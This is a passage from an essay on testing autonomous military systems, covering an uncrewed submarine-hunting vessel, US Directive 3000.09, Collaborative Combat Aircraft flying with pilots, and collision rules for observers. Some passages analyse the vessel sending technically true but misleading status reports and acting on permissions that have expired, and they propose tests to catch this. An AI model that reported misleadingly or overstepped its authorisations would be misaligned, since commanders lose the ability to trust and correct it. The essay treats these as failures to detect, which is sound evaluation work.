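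Authorisation can fail in two opposite ways. First, the vessel may need permission while the link is down, for example to use active sonar, which sends out sound and gives away its position. If it waits, it may lose the submarine. Second, the vessel may act on a permission after the reason for it has passed. For example, on Monday the commander allows the vessel to leave its patrol area to follow one submarine, and on Thursday, still out of contact, it leaves again to follow another. An expiry time on each permission would prevent this, but the vessel would have to wait more often.

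### What the commander needs back

The commander needs results and truthful reports of them, and the truthful reports are harder to get. The vessel has no crew, so unless another ship or an aircraft is nearby, almost everything he knows about the mission comes from the system whose performance he is trying to judge.

A report can mislead the commander even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the display reads "tracking", and the software uses that word for any contact detected in the last two hours. The submarine may have slipped away 110 minutes ago. Or the vessel may be following a decoy, with its sensors working properly and its reports arriving on time. Either case is worse for the commander than a report of a lost contact, because he would have responded to that by sending another vessel to search.

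If the vessel gives a confidence level with its reports, testers can check the figure. Out of 100 independent reports marked "90 per cent sure", about 90 should be right, give or take about six. If only 70 are right, the commander has been planning on information much less reliable than he thought. Testers need to know where the submarine really was to make this check. That is easy in a simulator, but at sea it means putting a recorder on a friendly submarine.

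### Testing the understanding of intent

Porter and colleagues ask testers to evaluate how a person issues the initial orders. The commander may intend one order but enter another in the control station's menus, so a test that starts with a correctly entered order leaves out one source of miscommunication.

Testers then need a standard for judging the vessel's choices. The Department of Defense guidebook lists common faults in requirements for autonomous behaviour, including being incomplete, subjective or untestable. "Do what the commander would want" has all three faults. Testers could give the same order and situation to ten experienced commanders separately and ask each which actions he or she would accept. If nine of them reject the short cut over the shoal, a vessel that takes it has failed. If they split evenly, the order is ambiguous, and the vessel should request clarification if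 the link is up or otherwise choose whichever action is easier to undo. Testers should also count unnecessary requests, because a vessel that queries every order would appear careful without being useful.

Changing a vessel's orders can cause further faults. To test for these, a tester can send the vessel after one submarine, then order it to break off and patrol elsewhere, delivering the messages late, twice or out of sequence. The vessel should follow the most recently issued order, even if an older one arrives after it. The tester also checks which permissions and restrictions the vessel still applies. Permission to enter a particular area for the old task should lapse, but a standing ban on entering neutral waters should remain in force.

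To test how the vessel handles lost contact, testers cut the link at awkward moments, such as just before a permission arrives or halfway through a pursuit. Continuing, waiting and heading home can all be reasonable responses, but the commander needs the vessel to follow the rule he expects, because he has only that rule to work out where it might be. When the link returns, the vessel should report the gap, including anything it lost track of.

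Testing can build up to a week of real silence. Porter and colleagues recommend fielding a difficult system's least risky abilities first, under supervision, while it records what it would have done with the riskier ones. They compare this with the training of medical residents. For the Sub Hunter, a supervisor could make the decisions during an ordinary patrol while the vessel logs its own choices. If those choices are sound for an hour at a time, the next patrols can try six hours, then a day. However, the logged choices are never carried out, so this method cannot show how the vessel would handle the effects, by the third day, of a bad turn it made on the first.

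If the vessel makes radio contact every six hours, a recall order waits three hours on average and six at most. A vessel with Sea Hunter's top speed of 27 knots could cover 162 nautical miles in six hours. The tester should send the recall when obeying it would most harm the mission, for instance just after the vessel has found its submarine. She should also send false recalls, because an enemy who can send one can turn the vessel away without sinking it. Stricter checks make this harder, but very strict ones may reject a genuine recall that arrives garbled.

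For misleading reports, testers create the fault themselves. They offer the vessel a decoy or degrade one of its sensors, and measure how long it takes before the reports reflect the problem. In developmental test, comparing the reports with the truth is enough. In operational test, the same reports go to a real commander, and the testers record whether he sends a second vessel, asks for more data or does nothing. (Trust questionnaires can add to this, but his decision is the thing that affects the mission.)

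A wrong action alone doesn't show that the vessel misunderstood its commander's intent. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and selection, and point out that testers can't tell from outside which one went wrong. Suppose the vessel abandons the submarine it was tracking. It may have stopped detecting the submarine, which is a perception fault. It may have reasoned badly, misjudging the submarine's course and concluding that it was about to enter neutral waters. Or it may have ranked another task higher, and only this looks like a failure to understand the intent. Testers need records from inside the system to distinguish these faults, which is one reason why Porter and colleagues want built-in data recording. If the vessel stores a full log during a silence and transmits a short summary afterwards, testers can also easily check the summary's accuracy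 against the log.

### 5,800 vessel-days without a collision

The commander also needs assurance about collisions. He can't realistically demand a 95 per cent chance that a deployment (3,600 vessel-days) passes without one, because showing this would take the 210,000 vessel-days of trials estimated earlier. Suppose instead he accepts at most one expected collision per deployment and wants 80 per cent confidence that the fleet meets this limit.

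One expected collision in 3,600 vessel-days is a rate of 1/3600 per vessel-day. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly at the limit gets through $T$ vessel-days without one with probability $e^{-T/3600}$. Testers can claim 80 per cent confidence once that probability has fallen to 20 per cent:

$$e^{-T/3600} = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 3600 \times \ln 5 \approx 5{,}800$$

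This would take the whole fleet 145 days, or four prototypes about four years, which is a long but conceivable trial.

The assurance is also weaker, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have at least one collision in 63 per cent of its deployments. A better fleet can also fail the trial by bad luck: one that collides half as often as the limit allows has only a 45 per cent chance of completing 5,800 vessel-days without a collision. Testers who want to allow one collision have to decide this before the trial and sail about 10,800 vessel-days.

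The constant rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose the trials take place in open ocean, but the deployed fleet spends a tenth of its time in straits where collisions are 50 times as likely. Its overall collision rate is then $0.9 + 0.1 \times 50 = 5.9$ times the rate the testers measured. The testers could correct for this if they knew how the fleet would divide its time and how much worse the straits were. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers of autonomous systems usually know this. They argue that statistical sampling won't work for these systems because nobody knows the distribution of situations to sample from.

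It is also doubtful that the vessels' results are independent. Machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, as Sparrow and colleagues warn, and perhaps at the same time across a whole force. If some pattern of waves and glare hides small boats from one vessel, it hides them from all 40. Forty vessels sailing for one day in the same weather then provide much less evidence than 40 separate days of sailing.

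A collision count also doesn't measure whether a vessel follows its commander's intent, so a vessel that circled an empty patch of sea for 90 days would pass. Testers could apply the same arithmetic to orders instead. If each vessel receives one order a day, a deployment involves 3,600 orders. To show that at most one misreading is expected per deployment, testers would need the vessels to interpret about 5,800 orders in a row acceptably. A simulator could run these much faster than a sea trial could. Most of the time would go into writing 5,800 orders that differ in ways that matter and finding commanders to judge the results.

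### How many vessels one person can command

Forty vessels under sparse supervision may have only one supervisor. Researchers who study the control of several robots use an estimate called fan-out for the number that one person can handle. Neglect time, $N$, is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time, $I$, is how long the person spends on it at each turn. Fan-out is then

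$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

While the first robot works alone, the person can serve $N/I$ others, which makes $N/I + 1$ robots in total. For one supervisor to handle 40 vessels that each take 5 minutes, the neglect time must be at least $39 \times 5 = 195$ minutes, so the supervisor must be able to leave each vessel alone for three and a quarter hours at a stretch.

That seems short for a ship built to spend months at sea, and with radio contact only every six hours, the vessel has to manage alone for longer than that anyway. The formula also shows how distrust increases the number of supervisors needed. A supervisor who won't leave any vessel alone for more than an hour can handle $60/5 + 1 = 13$ of them, so the fleet needs four supervisors on duty instead of one, even if the vessels could have coped without the extra attention.

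The estimate is best read as an upper limit. It assumes the supervisor works every minute, without meals or sleep, so round-the-clock cover needs several people in shifts. It also leaves out the time the supervisor takes to remember what a vessel was doing. If that adds 2 minutes per turn, the required neglect time rises from 195 minutes to 273.

Its most serious weakness is the assumption that vessels need attention one at a time. A storm or a shared software fault may leave all 40 needing help at once, and the last one then waits 195 minutes for its 5 minutes of attention. Neglect time also varies with the situation, shrinking in crowded waters or when the submarine's captain starts trying to evade pursuit. Testers can measure it in a simulator by leaving a vessel alone for longer and longer in each kind of situation until its performance drops below an agreed standard. The shortest neglect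 times matter more for staffing than the average, because vessels in those situations will need help before the supervisor gets to them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

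The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a vessel that only follows submarines, though it would cover the same vessel if it carried torpedoes. The case of an unarmed vessel that passes a submarine's position to an armed aircraft is less clear, because the directive counts tracking targets and cueing them to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The exclusion presumably still applies to the vessel, since it carries no weapon, while the aircraft's weapons come under the directive.

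Commanders must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must also use a weapon system in ways consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval, and with its operators' training. Testing therefore limits how a commander can use an armed Sub Hunter. If it was tested only in open ocean, he can't send it into a busy strait just because the mission has changed.

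The directive requires testers to provide "sufficient confidence" that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for unanticipated behaviour. The system must complete an engagement within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. During a silence it can't obtain input, so it must break off, which testers can check by cutting the link during a simulated attack. The directive also requires transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. These two requirements largely overlap with the tests of misleading reports and recall.

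Two of its requirements are in tension. Testers must confirm that the system can be reprogrammed quickly to correct unintended behaviour. But they must also check that changes made after initial operational testing haven't degraded critical safety features, and a new operating state may need its own tests. If a fleet completes 5,800 vessel-days without a collision and then receives new navigation software, its record shows, strictly speaking, only that the old software was safe enough.

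An armed vessel that chose for itself which submarines to attack would also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defensive systems don't need them.

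The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that US diplomats in 2016 called the vagueness deliberate, since the right level depends on the situation. The article also identifies a gap in the rules for semi-autonomous weapons. If a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. A Sub Hunter could face the same problem if it lost a submarine for two hours and then picked up a similar sound nearby, because the sound might come from a different submarine that the commander never selected.

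Other US policy has begun to move towards less human initiative. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A vessel that reports every six hours must wait for its next contact if it needs approval, whereas a commander who only monitors it may learn of an action hours after it happened.

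The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No new version seems to have been publicly announced since, but the deadline passed in September, so planners should check for one before they build a test around the 2023 wording.

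## Partnership: a fighter pilot and an autonomous wingman

Strausberger's example of a partnership is a fighter pilot and her autonomous wingman. Partnership differs from command in speed as well as in the balance of needs. The submarine hunter may go six hours without hearing from its commander, whereas a pilot and wingman can collide in less than five seconds if they turn the wrong way.

The example comes from Loyal Wingman, an Air Force Research Laboratory project. The laboratory wanted an uncrewed aircraft that could take off from a fixed airfield, team up with a fifth-generation fighter (a recent stealth type such as the F-22), complete its mission and return, all without relying on ground control. The Air Force's current programme is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), though many people still call the aircraft "loyal wingmen". Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production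 contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous jets that extend a crewed fighter's sensors and weapons and take on risks that its pilot would otherwise face.

### One evasive turn

Suppose a pilot and her wingman fly level and side by side, a kilometre apart, at 250 metres a second. A missile comes up from the ground ahead and both have to turn hard, at 6 g, which presses the pilot into her seat with six times her weight. The radius of such a turn is

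$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}} = \frac{250^2}{9.8\sqrt{35}} \approx 1{,}080 \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is gravity and $n$ is 6. If both aircraft turn right, they stay a kilometre apart all the way round. If she turns right and the wingman, which is on her right, turns left, they reach the same point after about 4.3 seconds. Either turn would be fine if the other aircraft matched it.

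In those few seconds the pilot needs the wingman to warn her of a launch she hasn't seen, turn the way she expects and leave her room. She may also want it to jam the missile's radar or draw the missile toward itself. The wingman needs her position and direction of flight. Once the missile has passed, it also needs her decision on whether to continue the attack and what it may shoot at. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a CCA test pilot expects that software could one day fly the aircraft from engine start to return to base, but still leaves target selection and the use of weapons to people.

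The dependence is unequal in at least two ways. A collision may kill the pilot, while the wingman is an aircraft that the Air Force bought partly to put at risk. A pilot leading four wingmen can also lose one and carry on, but if the enemy shoots her down, all four lose the person who authorises their weapons. Testers can examine that case by removing the lead pilot halfway through a simulated mission and recording whether another pilot can take over the wingmen, how long that takes and what the wingmen do in the meantime.

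The balance will probably also shift over the years. According to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*, Air Force officials plan to start the aircraft under pilots' supervision and gradually give them more independent roles. Pilots are already building tactics around them. In C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall recalls asking a crew developing those tactics why there wasn't more resistance. A young fighter pilot told him that the aircraft were going to save their lives. If both trends continue, pilots will rely more on wingmen that need less supervision, and the partnership will start to look like command.

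### Interdependence analysis

A dependence score measures how much two sides need each other, but not what they need each other for. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) made what each side needs the other for central to the design of machines that work with people. With Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, they turned this idea into a method called Coactive Design, whose main tool is a table called an interdependence analysis. An analyst fills it in as follows.

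1. Split the task into parts small enough to consider one at a time, and list what each part requires, such as a sensor, a skill or some piece of knowledge.
2. Take each team member in turn as the one who performs the part. Can they do all of it, do it but not reliably, contribute but not finish it alone, or not do it at all?
3. Ask what the other members could add. Their help may be essential, it may make success more likely or quicker, or they may have nothing to offer.
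4. Wherever one member needs or could use another, write down what has to be observable, predictable and directable for the help to work.

Observable means each side can perceive what matters about the other's condition and what the other knows about the situation. Predictable means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Directable means each can influence what the other does. All three apply in both directions, so the wingman must also be able to predict the pilot.

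The third step is easy to skip. Someone who only wants to divide the work will give each part to whichever side does it better and stop there, leaving the design with no channel for help that is useful but not essential.

For the evasive turn, the table might look like this:

| Part of the manoeuvre | Pilot | Wingman | What the partnership requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the missile | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | Each side's warning reaches the other |
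| Choose a direction | Can choose for both, given time | Can choose for itself | She can predict its choice, and override it if there is time |
| Turn without colliding | Flies her own aircraft | Flies itself | Each can observe where the other is and how it is turning |
| Distract the missile | Can release decoys | Can jam the missile or draw it away | She can direct how far it may sacrifice itself |
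| Regroup | Decides whether to go on | Can rejoin her but not decide | It can observe her decision, and she its damage, fuel and weapons |

Each row leads to a test. For the first row, suppose the pilot and the wingman each notice 90 per cent of launches and miss the rest independently. Together they notice 99 per cent, but the pilot benefits only if the wingman's warnings reach her in time. Testers can show a simulated launch to the wingman alone and measure how long the pilot takes to turn, then show one to the pilot alone and measure how long the wingman takes.

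The second row depends on how far away the missile is launched. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. If the pilot needs 3 seconds to take in the warning and 4 to choose a direction and send the order, and the wingman needs 1 to respond, 7 seconds remain for the turn. From 8 kilometres, no time remains. At short range she can't direct the wingman in time, so she has to be able to predict what it will do, probably from a rule set before take-off. Testers can freeze the simulator at the moment of launch, ask her which way the wingman will turn, and compare her answer with what it does. They can also find the shortest range at which her order still leaves the wingman enough time to turn.

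For the third, testers make both aircraft turn inwards from smaller and smaller distances and record the narrowest gap. Starting 500 metres apart instead of a kilometre leaves 3.0 seconds before a collision. In real flight they can keep the two aircraft 300 metres apart in height, so that a wrong turn spoils the run without causing a collision. Strausberger wants the wingman both to avoid collisions and to evade threats, so in at least one run these demands should conflict, with the wingman's best escape from the missile crossing the pilot's path.

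The test in the fourth row requires a setting that lets the pilot choose, before the fight, whether the wingman may sacrifice itself. Testers run the same attack with and without that permission and check that the wingman's behaviour changes. In the fifth row's test, they simulate the wingman being shot down but leave its last healthy status on the pilot's display, then time how long she keeps planning as if it were still there.

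The ratings in the table are judgements, and an engineer who overestimates the wingman's sensors will underrate how much help it needs. Pilots and engineers should probably fill in the table separately and compare their ratings. The rows where they disagree would be good places to start testing.

### Fort Carson: good scores, little trust

A 2020 US Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, shows why a tester shouldn't judge a partnership by its results alone. Crews in a manned vehicle worked with armed, uncrewed vehicles in live-fire gunnery and in training scenarios. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues compared the gunnery scores with the crews' own reports of trust and with an analysis of how the soldiers talked to each other.

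The teams often reached qualifying scores on the relevant gunnery standards, but trust across the crews was low to moderate. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the technology was early in its development and completely new to its users.

A crew that works around the automation can therefore earn the same score as one that works with it. To tell the two apart, testers need to log who or what did each task. They also need the machine's error rate on those tasks, because soldiers who refuse to rely on an immature system may be judging it correctly, for example when the automated aiming misses twice as often as the gunner.

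The higher-performing crews spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing. Testers could use radio recordings as a rough measure without interrupting anyone. The link may not be causal, since drilling may improve both a crew's shooting and its use of approved phrasing.

The soldiers could take a task back from their vehicles and still qualify, but a fighter pilot may not be able to do the same with a wingman because she is alone in the cockpit and has her own aircraft to fly. If she distrusts the wingman as much as the soldiers distrusted their vehicles, she is more likely to send it somewhere harmless. The tester will then see a safe, uneventful flight in which the pilot and wingman never worked together.

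### Pilots and AI in air combat

DARPA measured pilots' trust more directly in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In the agency's simulated contest in August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The contest showed how well the program could fight in a simulator, but it didn't test whether a pilot would let one fly while she did something else.

Test pilots at the University of Iowa flew in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI program's commands by hand, so that the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying. The back-seat pilot managed a battle on a display. Researchers compared the time the pilot spent on the battle with the time spent looking outside to check the flying.

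The design is neat because testers can see from the glances what the pilot does, without having to ask. Glances alone can still mislead, since a pilot may stop looking out because the battle on the screen has become busy. A tester can separate the effect of workload from that of flying quality by varying how busy the screen is and making the flying slightly wrong at random moments, under the safety pilot's control. If glances drop as workload rises but don't change with the quality of the flying, they mostly measure workload.

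The safety pilot in the front seat could refuse a dangerous command, so the pilot in the back risked less than he would have with the program alone, and the trust measured may have been partly trust in his colleague. The apparent AI pilot also flew the L-29 that the human was sitting in, so the two could not collide. A wingman flies a separate aircraft, and the pilot has to keep track of where it is as well as whether it flies well.

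Simulators avoid the danger altogether. Kendall calls simulations with a person in the cockpit the best tool for teaching pilots to use CCA because they allow many more trials than flying does. In the simulations he describes, pilots fight a battle together while their sensors show them simulated threats and friendly forces. C4ISRNET reports him as saying that the pilots with CCA are beating those without and "not losing any manned fighters".

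That is encouraging, but it's an anecdote from a supporter of the programme. If 30 simulated sorties pass without the loss of a crewed fighter, the true loss rate could still be almost 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A side with extra aircraft ought to win more often even if pilot and wingman cooperate badly. A fairer comparison would give the other side the same number of extra aircraft on fixed routes, so that any remaining difference would come from how the wingmen respond to the pilot and to the fight. Because nobody dies in a simulator, a pilot may also accept a wingman's judgement there that she would override in the air.

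### Where the Collaborative Combat Aircraft stand

In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for two CCA designs, the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44. It had not fielded either by the start of December. 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026) dates their first flights to August and October 2025. General Atomics paused its flight tests in 2026 after one of its aircraft crashed, then resumed them.

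The tests have since moved closer to the way pilots would fight:

| 2026 | Test | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| July | Exercise at Creech Air Force Base | An operational unit flew CCA alongside crewed aircraft |
| October | F-22 directs a YFQ-44A | One pilot gave broad orders to one uncrewed aircraft |
| 26 October | Formation flight | Several CCA manoeuvred as a group |
| December | Exercise Emerald Flag | Four CCA left for their first large exercise with crewed fighters |

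MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's operational test centre observed the Creech exercise under a new, faster process. The centre's commander said that test teams could use exercises like this one to collect data for fielding decisions, well ahead of the usual schedule. This approach involves real users early, but the people who run an exercise choose its events to suit training, so a tester who needs 20 missile launches from the wingman's blind side may get only two.

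The October flight is the closest match to Strausberger's example. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the F-22 pilot directed the uncrewed aircraft in the air. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and left the software to turn broad instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight shows that one pilot can direct one wingman in a planned demonstration, but not how many a pilot can direct while under attack. The later formation flight doesn't establish this either. In UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, the software maker Shield AI doesn't specify how many aircraft took part.

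Senior officers worry about overloading pilots. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, on a "massive cognitive load" that already overwhelms operators. He wants an interface as simple to use as a phone. Companies have mostly offered tablets. Lockheed Martin says it has demonstrated one that lets the pilot of an F-22 or F-35 direct several drones, though TWZ notes doubts about how well tablets work in single-seat jets.

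The Army has the same problem in its helicopters. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Major General Cain Baker complains of cockpits with several iPads and too many data feeds. He contrasts this with the old teams of scout and attack helicopters, in which the scout's crew knew what he needed and didn't call him every two seconds. He remembers a predictability that made most messages unnecessary.

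If flying and fighting take roughly 40 seconds of a pilot's attention in every minute and each wingman takes another 6, three wingmen bring her to 58 seconds and a fourth to 64, more than the minute she has. Testers could run the same simulated mission with one, two and four wingmen and see whether her own flying suffers by counting missed radio calls and timing her responses to missile warnings. If four wingmen slow her response by 2 seconds, that is nearly half of the 4.3 seconds she has to correct a wrong turn.

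The Emerald Flag exercise may show more. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for it. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit that prepares CCA for service, said beforehand that small steps like this produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and that he expected those lessons to be as valuable as learning whether the radio works. He may well be right, but trust is hard to report if nobody measures it. Asking pilots even one question after each flight, such as which tasks they would hand to the wingman next time, would give testers answers to compare across pilots.

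### Correct and unexpected

The most informative account of what CCA tests are like for a pilot is a test pilot's article in War on the Rocks. The pilot's job was to take control if the software went wrong. On the first live flight of the programme's core autonomy software in a CCA, the software had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area and decide for itself which way to turn at the edges. It made an inappropriate turn, so the test pilot commanded the aircraft to fly a heading chosen before the flight. This made it less likely to turn in another unexpected direction and cause a mid-air collision.

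In that case the surprise was a mistake. But the same pilot argues that crews will also have to get used to behaviour that is correct but unexpected, because much of the reason for using such software is to find solutions people wouldn't think of. Existing manuals treat a surprise as a malfunction, so pilots who follow them will stop the wingman whenever it finds a good solution they didn't expect.

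Suppose one surprising manoeuvre in 20 is a fault. A pilot who stops every surprising manoeuvre cancels 19 good ones for each fault she catches, which is worthwhile only if letting a fault run does more than 19 times as much harm as cancelling a good manoeuvre. It surely does when the wingman is a few hundred metres away, since the fault could kill her, but it may not when the wingman is 30 kilometres ahead, looking for radars.

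This also suggests how a wingman can be both inventive and predictable. The pilot needs to predict the wingman's actions that could affect her in the next few seconds, chiefly where it will be and whether it will fire, but not how it searches a valley. A test can therefore mix faults with useful but unexpected actions, both near her and far away, and record how many of each she stops. An overall count of interventions wouldn't distinguish a careful pilot, who mostly stops faults, from a nervous one, who also stops useful actions.

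The test pilot also warns against judging how hard a task is for software by how hard people find it. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human crew hardly notices, but software trained on rectangles may start cutting across corners. Testers should vary details that look trivial, such as the shape of the area, at least as much as they vary the enemy's tactics.

Software updates make it harder to keep a wingman predictable. Kendall, who once flew in an AI-controlled F-16, recalls that the testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight for the next day's flight. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to work with CCA the same way. The Air Force also plans to hold a competition and choose one main software supplier for the first CCA by summer 2027, but Military Times reports that it may license software from any of six companies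 over six years. A pilot may therefore spend months learning how her wingman behaves and then have to fly with different software in the same airframe. Testers could repeat the frozen-simulator test after every update. If pilots who predicted 18 turns out of 20 before an update predict only 12 after it, they need more training hours with the new version, even if it flies better.

### The word "peer"

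Strausberger uses "peer" in his summary and "observer" in his diagram without explaining why. He describes the words in the summary only as "descriptors to convey differences". He gives human-machine teaming and manned-unmanned teaming as other names for partnership.

The summary lists partnership separately, so "peer" most likely means the observer. The word makes some sense for a merchant captain who meets the submarine hunter at sea, since neither ship has authority over the other and both follow the same rules. It fits a pedestrian beside a truck convoy much less well.

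A test plan is better off without the word "peer", which readers who see only the summary could easily take to mean the wingman. Peers have equal standing, so a tester who read it that way might look for a wingman that can argue with the pilot or refuse an order. Being closely coupled to the pilot doesn't make the wingman her equal. It may have to refuse an order that would fly it into her aircraft, but that is a safety limit set by the designers, and she should know about it before take-off. The terms "observer" and "partner" avoid the confusion.

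### Teammates or tools

People who work on these machines also disagree about whether to call them teammates. Johnson and colleagues want machines that work "less like tools and more like teammates". The Coactive Design paper explains that a remotely steered tool needs constant attention, while an independent automaton needs none but doesn't adjust to anyone. A pilot under fire can't steer a second aircraft, but she still needs it to adjust to what she does.

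The strongest practical reason to call the relationship a partnership is that it changes what testers evaluate. Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that testers treat the human and the machine together as the system under test, and that the two train together beforehand. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives a medical example of what can go wrong otherwise. An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that emerged only in the field. The same committee wants tests at and beyond the limits of what the AI can do, where people may suddenly have to take over work they didn't expect, but it found little research or guidance on how to run them.

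One argument for calling the wingman a "tool" is that it keeps responsibility with the pilot. People don't blame a tool for what its user does with it, but a pilot could use "my teammate did it" as an excuse. The word "teammate" may also lead a pilot to expect abilities that no one has built, such as noticing when she is tired. Wacquez and colleagues, who doubt that a robot can betray anyone, would presumably be uneasy about the word too. The War on the Rocks test pilot, who has worked with the aircraft, compares the job to handling a dog. A handler relies on the dog's judgement about a scent but remains responsible if it bites someone. The test pilot also wants a manual for supervising systems, as distinct from leading people.

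Whether testers evaluate the wingman as a tool or as part of a team affects which failures they miss. Suppose the wingman makes a safe but startling turn, and the pilot flinches and abandons the attack. The wingman would pass a test of it as a tool, because it kept its distance and followed its orders, but the pair has failed. Now suppose the wingman drifts too close on every approach and an alert pilot edges away each time. The pair succeeds, so the wingman may pass a team test even though it will eventually hit a less alert pilot's aircraft. Testers need to score the wingman and the pair separately, on the same flights if possible, and look most closely at the flights where the two scores differ.

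Testing the pair also takes more pilots. Runs with the same pilot resemble each other, so a hundred of them tell testers less than a hundred runs with different people. If each pilot flies $m$ of the $n$ runs and a share $\rho$ of the variation in results comes from differences between pilots, the trial is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Take 200 runs and a $\rho$ of 0.1. With two pilots flying 100 runs each, the trial is worth about 18 independent runs. With 20 pilots flying 10 each, it is worth about 105. A programme that relies on a couple of expert test pilots will learn a lot about the aircraft and rather little about the partnership.

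Human wingmen usually get better as they fly with the same leader. A pilot who has practised with one CCA has in effect practised with every other CCA that runs the same software, until the next update. Testers can measure how much practice with a particular version helps by giving half the pilots the version they trained on and the other half a newer one. If both groups do equally well, later updates of a similar size may only require testing the aircraft, without pilots. If the group with the newer version does worse, testers have to include pilots in the trial each time the software changes.

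## Observers: other ships, drivers and pedestrians

A merchant captain who meets an autonomous vessel is an observer, as are a motorist who comes up behind a robotic convoy and a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of it. A pilot can train with her wingman's new software before she flies beside it, but the captain has had no training and may not know that nobody is aboard the vessel.

Such meetings will become more common at sea. *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Military Times, 2026) reports that a Navy official expects the fleet of medium uncrewed surface vessels to grow from around four in April 2026 to more than 30 by 2030, alongside thousands of smaller boats and uncrewed aircraft.

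### As if somebody were aboard

Strausberger wants observers to be able to carry on as if a person were driving. Making the machine behave like a human driver or helmsman is neither strictly necessary nor enough to achieve this, though it is the obvious approach.

People who meet an autonomous vehicle for the first time have only their experience of human drivers to guide them. Razin and Feigh found in 2020 that drivers rated human-driven and autonomous vehicles differently on performance but expected both to follow the same laws and norms of the road. A motorist may doubt a robotic truck's competence and still assume it will let her merge. People who met the truck every day would soon get used to behaviour no human driver shows, such as stopping whenever someone stands near the kerb.

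Copying human steering isn't enough, because people also rely on communicating with whoever is in control. Pedestrians catch a driver's eye before stepping off the kerb, and captains radio another ship's crew to ask what they intend to do. A vessel that steers like a good helmsman but never answers the radio will still worry the captains around it. Developers also have to decide which people to copy, because many drivers have bad habits such as tailgating.

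An uncrewed machine's resemblance to a crewed one can itself do harm. The skipper of a sinking fishing boat may head for a grey ship because he believes its crew will rescue him, and lose twenty minutes before discovering that it has no crew. A more useful standard for testers is that an observer's ordinary expectations should lead to a safe action. If the machine can't meet one of those expectations, it has to make this obvious while the observer still has time to do something else.

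### Three encounters and one misunderstanding

At sea, the ordinary expectations are written down. Mariners call the international collision regulations COLREGs. When two ships under engine power can see each other and risk colliding, the regulations distinguish three encounters:

- **Head-on:** both ships turn to starboard (right), so that they pass left side to left side.
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its own starboard side gives way, normally by passing behind. The other "stands on", which means that it keeps its course and speed.
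- **Overtaking:** the ship coming up from behind keeps clear of the one ahead.

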